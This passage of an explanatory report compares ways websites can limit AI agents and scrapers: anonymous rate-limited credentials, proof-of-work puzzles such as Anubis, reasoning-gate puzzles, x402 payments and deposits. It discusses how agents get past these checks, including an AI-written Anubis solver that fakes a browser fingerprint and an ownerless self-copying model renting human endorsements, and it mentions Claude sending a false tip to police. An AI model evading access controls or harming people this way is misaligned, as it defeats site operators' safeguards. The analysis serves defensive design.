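Neither design is a finished standard. The IETF's Privacy Pass group adopted ARC in October 2025 but abandoned it on July 22, 2026, because it could not find an attractive version that would stop quantum computers from linking visits, according to the draft's history page, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*. Each ARC use includes a tag computed from a secret that stays the same. Patton explains that a quantum computer could work backwards from the tags to link the visits, so someone could record traffic now and link it later. One possible fix needs computing time that grows in proportion to the number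 of uses.

ACT doesn't have this weakness, but it is at an earlier stage. The February 2026 draft by Schlesinger and Meunier was an individual proposal, due to expire that August.

### Giving an unattested agent an allowance

The most ambitious plan is *Private Access Control Tokens* (PACT), which Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. In July, engineers from three of these companies set out a design in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026). The design divides the work between an *anchor*, which already knows the user and vouches for her, and a *moderator*, which sets limits for one or more websites.

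Suppose the hobbyist pays for a VPN, one of Mozilla's examples. The VPN company acts as an anchor and gives her software an endorsement. When her agent first visits the camera shop, it exchanges the endorsement for a credential from the shop's moderator, who then adjusts the credential according to how the agent behaves. The shop learns that an anchor it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one. The VPN company doesn't learn that she is looking at cameras.

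Nobody has to vouch for her model or code, so she can fine-tune the model every weekend without asking anyone. She also avoids the permanent identifier that comes with signing. The credential doesn't show whether an agent or a person is using it. Her network address, cookies and the timing of her requests could still identify her, as could the delivery address she has to give when she orders something.

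A moderator that serves many shops can also cut an agent's access at all of them if it misbehaves at one, without any shop learning who the agent was. Pairwise pseudonyms prevent this kind of shared ban. As with a shared blocklist, a mistaken ban would also apply at every shop.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a related system for bots in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. For example, a website's owner might learn that a crawler belongs to a group whose operators have agreed to behave well, but not which operator sent it.

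These systems work well against high-volume scraping. With a limit of 100 pages a day, the scraper who wants a million pages a day would need 10,000 VPN subscriptions instead of 10,000 domains. At $5 a month each, the subscriptions would cost $50,000 a month.

They do much less about a single harmful action. The most that one credential can cost a service is roughly

N × h,

where N is the number of actions it allows and h is the harm from each. For 100 product pages at $0.10 each, that is $10. For one fraudulent bank transfer, it is $2,000, and no limit above zero would reduce it. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police was also a single form, which any reasonable allowance would have permitted.

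Harm discovered late is also a problem, because the shop can lower a balance only while it is handling a request. If a customer reports a fraudulent order three weeks later, the shop can't tell which credential placed it, because the system prevents anyone from linking the visits. With ACT, the shop could hold back the replacement credential until the payment was safe, but an honest customer's agent would then have to wait weeks for it.

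### Who may vouch

Whether the plan works for the hobbyist depends on which anchors shops accept. She may have a VPN subscription, but someone else may have only an email account or a library card. Letting any organisation act as an anchor creates several problems, which Mozilla describes in some detail.

An endorsement can reveal more about its owner than her name might. For example, a shop could see that hers came from a support forum for people with a particular illness. The list of all her anchors could also identify her. Mozilla's solution is *issuer blinding*, which uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that her endorsement comes from one of the anchors on the moderator's list without revealing which one.

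Hiding which anchor endorsed a visitor makes careless or dishonest anchors hard to find. If an anchor sells endorsements to a spammer, the moderator can't tell which anchor endorsed the spammer. Mozilla suggests that each visitor's software send an encrypted record of its anchor. Several computers would then combine these records into a score for each anchor without reading any single record. Without such scores, moderators would probably accept endorsements from only a few well-known anchors.

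A moderator that can't see which anchor endorsed a newcomer has to give every newcomer the same starting limit, and Mozilla accepts that the weakest anchor will determine how high that limit can be. If the camera shop also accepts an anchor that endorses anyone who solves a CAPTCHA, and each solution costs the scraper a fifth of a cent, his 10,000 credentials cost $20 instead of $50,000 a month. The shop then has to lower the limit for everyone or drop that anchor and exclude the people who have no other.

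A ban is also less effective against someone who can get several endorsements. A moderator can refuse to accept the same endorsement twice, but a person with accounts at six anchors could start over five times.

rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) argues that researchers, archives, Tor users and people with unusual browsers will have no issuer to vouch for them. It also expects a trade in farmed tokens, and fears that the companies will respond by requiring approved hardware, as Web Environment Integrity would have allowed.

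Mozilla replies that visitors without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, so they would be no worse off than today. This is only partly reassuring, because the same article reports that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. Scrapers can easily get past a CAPTCHA, so a shop has a reason to remove that option once most customers have tokens.

### When proof becomes a requirement

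Cloudflare itself has warned of this danger. A system that lets people prove something can come to require it, and what they have to prove can change. Today a token might show that someone solved a CAPTCHA. The same software could later show that they have an Apple or Google account, or an approved device, which would exclude people with older devices.

The PACT announcement describes the tokens in two ways. Mozilla wants them to show that a visitor has something scarce, and a script running overnight could meet that condition. Cloudflare's press release says the tokens will come from sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" and prove that a human is in the loop. If shops required proof of a human, the hobbyist's price checker could fail even though she pays for it and it loads only 20 pages a morning.

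Cloudflare's test is whether anyone anywhere can build their own device or browser and still reach the web. PACT could pass if shops accept anchors that work regardless of what software a person runs. It would fail if phones from two manufacturers became the only endorsement that mattered, and Cloudflare says that in that case "we should stop". Cloudflare could stop developing the system and change its own defaults, but it couldn't make other companies stop using tokens that already worked.

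Cloudflare would build it anyway, because websites already demand logins, block VPNs and collect fingerprints. A token request at least lets people see what a site is asking for, and their browser can refuse. That is a good argument for replacing fingerprinting with tokens, but a weaker one if sites demand both.

### An agent with no human owner

An ownerless model could probably get these tokens. In a demonstration, Cloudflare gave an agent three credits and noted that the issuer could first require it to log in or complete a *proof of work*, a calculation that uses up computing time. A model that rents its own servers can do the calculation. It could also buy a VPN subscription, since some VPN companies accept cryptocurrency and $5 a month is little to an agent that earns $200 a week. The MoLE draft allows for automation that acts on nobody's behalf, such as autonomous crawlers.

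Moderators could accept only anchors that check for a human, but the model could then rent a person's endorsement, as it could rent a World ID. A registry's operator can at least look up who lent out an identity, but anonymity would make a rented endorsement harder to discover because an anchor can't trace where people use its endorsements.

The limits would still slow a model that spreads by copying itself. Only one request can use an ACT credential at a time, which Schlesinger lists as one of ACT's advantages, so 50 copies sharing a credential would have to take turns and would drain the same balance. To work in parallel, each copy would need its own credential, but at $5 a month, most copies that could pay for a server could pay for that too.

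## Charging for access instead of asking for identity

An ownerless model with some money could buy or rent most of the credentials a shop might ask for. The shop could instead charge for each request without asking who is calling. This requires no credential issuer or allowlist, and a hobbyist's weekend project can pay as easily as a large company's product.

### When a price stops only the abuser

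Let a be what one request is worth to an abuser, and v what it is worth to a legitimate user. A price of c per request stops the abuser and keeps the user if

a < c < v.

Suppose a scraper can sell a copy of a million product pages for $100, so each page is worth $0.0001 to him, and the hobbyist values a page at $0.05. If the shop charges $0.001 per page, the scraper would have to pay $1,000 for data worth $100, while the hobbyist would pay two cents for her 20 pages each morning.

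No such price exists when a request is worth more to the abuser than to the user. A fraudulent bank transfer might earn a thief $2,000, while an honest customer gains perhaps $2 by having her agent make a transfer for her. Any fee high enough to stop the thief would also stop the customer. The same can happen with ordinary pages, since a rival shop that uses the prices to undercut its competitor might value each page at $0.10 and keep paying after the hobbyist had given up.

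The shop also has to decide whom to charge. Most shops want people to read their pages for free, and an agent that passes for a person would too. Charging only agents therefore depends on bot detection, just as refusing them does. But a low price gives an agent less reason to disguise itself than a refusal does, because paying may be cheaper than hiding.

### Paying with computing time

A site can charge for access in computing time instead of money. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed this for email. They didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp, so they wanted the computing time to be trivial for one message but prohibitive for a million.

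Their solution was a *pricing function*, a calculation f with three properties. It takes a moderate amount of work, doing many of them together is no cheaper per calculation, and anyone can check the answer easily. Sending an email would go like this:

1. The sender's software combines the message, the time and the recipient's address into a number x.
2. It computes y = f(x), which might take ten seconds.
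3. It sends y along with the message.
4. The recipient's software checks y, which might take a hundredth of a second. If y is wrong or the time is too old, it throws the message away.

One of their functions is a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. If the prime is 23, a square root of 13 is 6, because 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 13. Checking a root takes one multiplication, but finding one takes roughly a thousand when the prime has about 300 digits. The number whose root is needed depends on the recipient's address, so a spammer has to find a new root for every person he writes to.

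Even this first proposal let recipients exempt a list of friends from the calculation and let a central authority sell approved bulk senders a shortcut. Dwork and Naor wanted to restrain access without prohibiting it, but some legitimate senders would still have needed to be on a list.

Adam Back came up with a simpler puzzle in 1997, before he knew of their work. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes how the sender's computer combines the name of the service, the time and a number, then hashes the result. It keeps changing the number until the hash starts with k zeros in binary. Because a hash looks random, the best method is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the recipient still needs only one hash to check the answer.

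The service has to store the answers people have already used, though it can delete them once they expire. A website can also set its own challenge for each visitor, which prevents an attacker from saving up a year's worth of answers and using them all on one day. It also lets the website make the puzzle harder when it is busy. Back acknowledged that the system favours people with fast processors.

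### Why puzzles failed against spam

The pricing condition assumes that everyone pays the same price c, but a puzzle costs some people more than others. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how much this difference matters for email. They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists.

They first considered a spammer who buys his own computers. Each costs about $1 a day to run, and he wants to make $1 a day in profit from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per email, and at that price each computer needs to send 2,000 emails a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle must take at least 43 seconds to make this unprofitable. The average computer sent 60 emails a day and could still send 33 times that many. But the spammer would buy fast machines, and even the fairest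 puzzles then available ran four times faster on some computers than on others. An honest sender with a slow computer could therefore send only about eight times the average number of emails.

Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic that spammers would use other people's computers. If spammers controlled a million hijacked machines, keeping spam to at most 1% of the volume of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day. Each puzzle would then have to take 346 seconds, and honest senders would also be limited to 250 emails a day, about four times the average.

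Many people need more than that, because they send a lot of email at once when they turn on a computer. In one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, the 43-second puzzle would have delayed about 5% of senders in their busiest hours, and the 346-second puzzle about 13%.

Liu and Camp (2006) replied in *Proof of Work can Work* that the puzzles don't have to be equally hard for everyone. In their simpler model, a new sender's puzzles take 350 seconds each. After 14 emails with none flagged by the spam filter, the time drops to 10 seconds. If the filter flags an email, the time goes back up to 350 seconds for the next 14. With a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email, their simulated spammer spent an average of 349 seconds per email and an honest sender spent 52.

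This fixes the calculation, but it brings back the need to recognise senders. The filter has to keep a record for each network address, and an honest newcomer would need about 80 minutes of computing to send her first 14 emails. One false flag would add about another 80 minutes. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen suggested setting a puzzle only for messages that look like spam, so that nobody would need a reputation. A website could similarly set harder puzzles for suspicious requests, but how well this worked would depend on how accurately the website identified them.

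Neither idea caught on. The spam expert John Levine later wrote to a mailing list for network operators that Microsoft had tried a puzzle system for a while, but that all such schemes had failed. One reason was that criminals with hijacked machines have far more computing power than legitimate senders.

### Anubis and the crawlers

Puzzles returned in 2025 as a defence against AI crawlers. Anubis is a free program that makes visitors solve a puzzle like Back's before they can reach a website. Duke University Libraries began using it that June. The library had tried adding computing capacity, but the bots used up whatever it added, and they came from too many addresses to block.

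Anubis gives the visitor's browser a string of characters. The browser has to find a number that, when appended to the string, produces a hash starting with four zeros. Each hexadecimal digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so this takes 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy solved one puzzle with the number 47224, which produced a hash starting with 000043f7. A browser that finds such a number receives a pass that normally lasts a week.

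This approach has greatly reduced traffic on some websites. In a forum thread about open-access libraries, *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, someone who helps run the journal platform Journal.fi reported a 60–70% drop. They had received no reports of real visitors being blocked, although visitors who gave up might not have written in.

The cost of the puzzles can't explain this drop. In *Anubis*, Ormandy assumed that 11,508 websites used the Anubis program, one for each of the project's GitHub stars. A free cloud computer can try about two million hashes a second, so it could earn a week's access to all of them in about six minutes. Millions of sites would have to adopt Anubis before solving the puzzles cost one cent a month.

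Anubis probably works because many scrapers are too simple to attempt the puzzle. Its developer explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that the most common ones can't run JavaScript, the language of the programs that websites send to browsers. A scraper that solves the puzzle gets in. When Fayolle and colleagues tested Anubis, it stopped all three basic scraping tools but let through all three browser automation programs and all six AI agents.

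Scrapers can also learn to solve the puzzles. The encyclopedia article *Anubis (software)* cites an August 2025 report in which the code-hosting site Codeberg said that many AI scrapers had started doing so. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, had expected this, pointing out that people who run scrapers on other people's computers have little reason to care about the extra processing.

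AI has made it easier to write the code, too. In July 2026 the programmer Farid Zakaria asked an AI model to read a Linux mailing list that Anubis protects. The model wrote a tool that solves the puzzle and also imitates Chrome's fingerprint, according to Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*

The puzzle is harder on ordinary visitors than on scrapers. Zakaria estimates that a purpose-built program solves it in 1.3 milliseconds and a browser in 130, and that a person waits between one and five seconds in all. The wait is longer on an old phone, and the puzzle drains its battery. LWN decided against Anubis partly because it shuts out people who have turned JavaScript off.

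The weekly pass makes the difference larger, because a scraper that solves one puzzle can use the pass for thousands of pages, while a person may read two. Dwork and Naor had required that doing things in bulk not reduce the work needed for each one. The website could limit how many pages each pass covers or require a new puzzle for every page, but then a person who reads a lot would have to keep waiting.

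### Charging in tokens

A puzzle could instead make an AI agent's language model do expensive work. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, generate word puzzles that require several steps of reasoning and some general knowledge, so the model has to produce a lot of text to reach the answer. Solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as creating them. A browser agent took two to five minutes to get through a test website, while people took 11 minutes and solved only some of the puzzles.

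A hijacked home computer can calculate hashes but usually can't run a capable language model, so stolen machines are less useful for solving these puzzles. A thief could still use a stolen account with an AI company. The ratio of 9.2 is also small compared with Hashcash, where finding an answer takes thousands of times more work than checking it. Because people do badly on these puzzles, a shop could use them only for visitors it already believed to be agents.

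The hobbyist would bear the full burden of solving the puzzle. A large company can run a model more cheaply than she can on her own graphics card, and if her model is small, it may be unable to solve the puzzle. Kumar and colleagues recommend adjustable difficulty for this reason.

### Paying with money

Charging for access avoids some of these problems, since a dollar is worth the same whatever computer it comes from. Web servers have long been able to request payment by replying with the code 402, "Payment Required", just as they reply with 404 when a page doesn't exist. For decades hardly anyone used 402, because there was no standard way to pay.

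The cryptocurrency company Coinbase wrote a protocol called *x402* to fill this gap. Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* (2025) describes the exchange. Suppose an agent wants a review from a camera magazine:

1. The agent requests the page.
2. The magazine's server replies with code 402, the price (say, $0.001) and where to send the money.
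3. The agent's software checks that the price is within its budget. It then signs a payment with the key to its digital wallet and repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. A payment company checks the signature and transfers the money.
5. The server sends the review and a receipt.

The agent usually pays in a *stablecoin*, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar. It needs no account or subscription with the magazine, so the hobbyist's agent could pay a site it had never visited. The magazine sees a wallet address but not who owns the wallet. U.Today, a cryptocurrency news site, notes that these payments leave a public trail that may reveal the payer's behaviour. An agent that always used the same wallet would therefore have a permanent identifier, as it does when it signs its requests with the same key.

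Cloudflare has also proposed a version in which the agent pays later. The agent uses its Web Bot Auth key to sign a promise to pay, and the website adds up the charges and bills the agent by card at the end of the day. This is cheaper than settling thousands of tiny payments individually, and it leaves time for disputes. But the website has to know whose account to bill, so the agent still has to identify itself.

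By March 2026, x402 had handled more than 100 million transactions, according to U.Today. The count doesn't show how much money changed hands or how many payments were tests. It is also small compared with the more than one billion 402 replies requesting payment that sites on Cloudflare were already sending every day in 2025. Most of those requests went unanswered.

Cloudflare's own scheme, *pay per crawl*, started in 2025 as a private trial for crawlers. A crawler in the trial collects pages all day and then pays one bill by card or bank transfer. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that on August 4, 2026, the company announced wallets for agents and extended paid access from crawlers to any caller. A person sets the agent's budget once, and the agent spends from it. Identity is optional, although a website may still require it.

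Cloudflare gives the example of a recipe site that never made money from advertising and could charge a fraction of a cent per visit instead. If that price covers the cost of serving a page and leaves some profit, the owner may be happy for a scraper to buy a million pages, so the price doesn't have to deter anyone.

Another of its examples is a nonprofit that gives data away up to a limit and charges heavy users who exceed it. This is better for hobbyists than charging from the first page. But the nonprofit would need accounts or anonymous tokens to enforce the free limit, because only a site that charges for every page can ignore who is making the request.

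Charging for access doesn't stop an agent that pays from a stolen wallet, either. Like a spammer using a hijacked computer, it spends someone else's resources, and stablecoin payments are hard to reverse.

### Deposits

A *deposit* is money that the agent hands over in advance and gets back if it behaves. Because an honest agent expects its money back, the shop could ask for a deposit far larger than any fee it could charge.

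Suppose an abuser gains g from an action, and the chance that he loses his deposit D is q. The deposit deters him if

qD > g.

Honest agents will sometimes lose their deposits by mistake. If this happens with probability f, and the action is worth v to the user, she will still go ahead if

fD < v.

A suitable deposit exists if g/q is less than v/f. A fee works only when the action is worth more to the user than to the abuser, but a deposit can work even when the action is worth much less to the user, if mistakes are rare.

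The first two rows of the table use the error rates that Liu and Camp took from spam filters, with q = 99% and f = 1%. The last row assumes a worse judge, with q = 50% and f = 5%.

| Action | Abuser's gain | Value to the user | Deposit needed | User's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | $60 | $3 | $61 | $0.61 |
| Bank transfer | $2,000 | $2 | $2,020 | $20.20 |
| Small order, worse judge | $60 | $3 | $120 | $6 |

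A deposit of $61 protects the small order, which no fee could do. The bank transfer is still not worthwhile for the customer, because even rare mistakes cost her more than the convenience is worth. With the worse judge, the deposit no longer protects the small order either.

The shop would need to hold the deposit until it was fairly sure the order was genuine. If that takes three weeks, the hobbyist loses about 18 cents in interest on $61 at 5% a year, which she could probably accept. But she also needs $61 to spare, and orders at ten shops would tie up $610. One deposit couldn't safely cover all ten, because an attacker could cheat every shop on the same afternoon and lose only $61.

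Somebody also has to decide whether the agent misbehaved. If the shop decides and keeps the deposit, it earns $61 for every customer it falsely accuses. An independent judge would be fairer, but a hearing could easily cost more than the deposit, and the hobbyist might give up the $61 rather than spend an afternoon arguing.

There are less burdensome ways to discourage false accusations. The forfeited money could go to a charity, so that the shop gains nothing. The shop could put down a deposit of its own, which it would lose if the judge rejected its complaint. Under these rules, though, a shop that can't recover its losses may not bother to report fraud.

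Another option is to ignore occasional complaints. Laurie and Clayton mention Bonded Sender, a 2002 email programme in which companies that sent a lot of email put up a bond and lost part of it if too many recipients complained. This kind of threshold works for a company that sends millions of emails, but not for an agent that places one order, because there is no average to judge.

### What a price does to the four callers

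The large company's agent can pay, but a price might change how it shops. An agent that looks at 5,000 websites to find one camera, as in Matthew Prince's example, would owe $5 at $0.001 per page. Its operator would have a reason to visit fewer sites or reuse a page it fetched for another customer an hour earlier, which would cut traffic without anyone setting a limit.

The consumer product whose maker doesn't sign its requests could pay too, and the shop would no longer need to recognise it. But its maker may not want to pay if the product already passes for a person and reads the same pages for free.

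The hobbyist can afford two cents a day at one shop. If she checks 20 cameras at each of 200 shops, she owes $4 a day, or about $1,460 a year, and she would probably drop most of the shops. What people will pay also depends on how much money they have, not only on how much they want something. A student with no research budget who needs a million pages for her thesis would owe $1,000, the same as the scraper. The shop could give her a discount, but then she would have to prove that she was a student.

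On the other hand, a wallet may be easier for some people to get than a credential. Someone without a passport can hold stablecoins, and so can someone with good reason to hide her name.

The ownerless model can also pay. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that AI models cost a lot to run, which he considers the only limit the technology itself places on their copying. Charging for access adds to that cost. Suppose a model earns $200 a week and spends $168 on computing. At $0.001 per page, it could read 32,000 pages a week before losing money. Each of fifty copies would have to earn enough to pay for its own pages.

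A price therefore limits how far such a model can spread, but doesn't keep it out. The effect depends on what the model does. The charge would be significant for an agent that reads thousands of pages to write a blog post, but negligible for one that earns its money from a few fraudulent transfers. Puzzles like Anubis's would cost it almost nothing, since it already rents a computer.

### One operator with many agents

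World argues that small payments don't solve this problem. According to U.Today's account of the argument, one operator can run many agents that each pay, and the website can't tell how many people it is dealing with. World has an interest in this conclusion because its AgentKit lets an agent prove that a unique human is behind it. Erik Reppel, who founded x402 and works at Coinbase, also supports combining payment with identity, and his protocol gains users from the partnership.

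The argument is right about goods that a shop wants to share out among people. Suppose the camera shop has 500 limited-edition cameras that a scalper can resell at a profit of $200 each. A fee of $0.001 per request won't deter him, and a fee high enough to stop him would also charge each genuine collector $200. The shop needs to know that its 500 buyers are 500 different people, just as a company offering free trials needs to know that each trial goes to a different person.

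The case for asking agents for identity is much weaker when each request does a small amount of damage on its own. A scraper who splits a million page views among 1,000 agents still pays for a million page views. If the price is higher than a page is worth to him, he loses money on every agent he adds, and the site doesn't need to know that they are all his.

Websites that use AgentKit can ask for payment, proof of a unique human, or both. The camera shop could charge agents a tenth of a cent to read its pages and ask for the proof only when they try to buy one of the 500 cameras.
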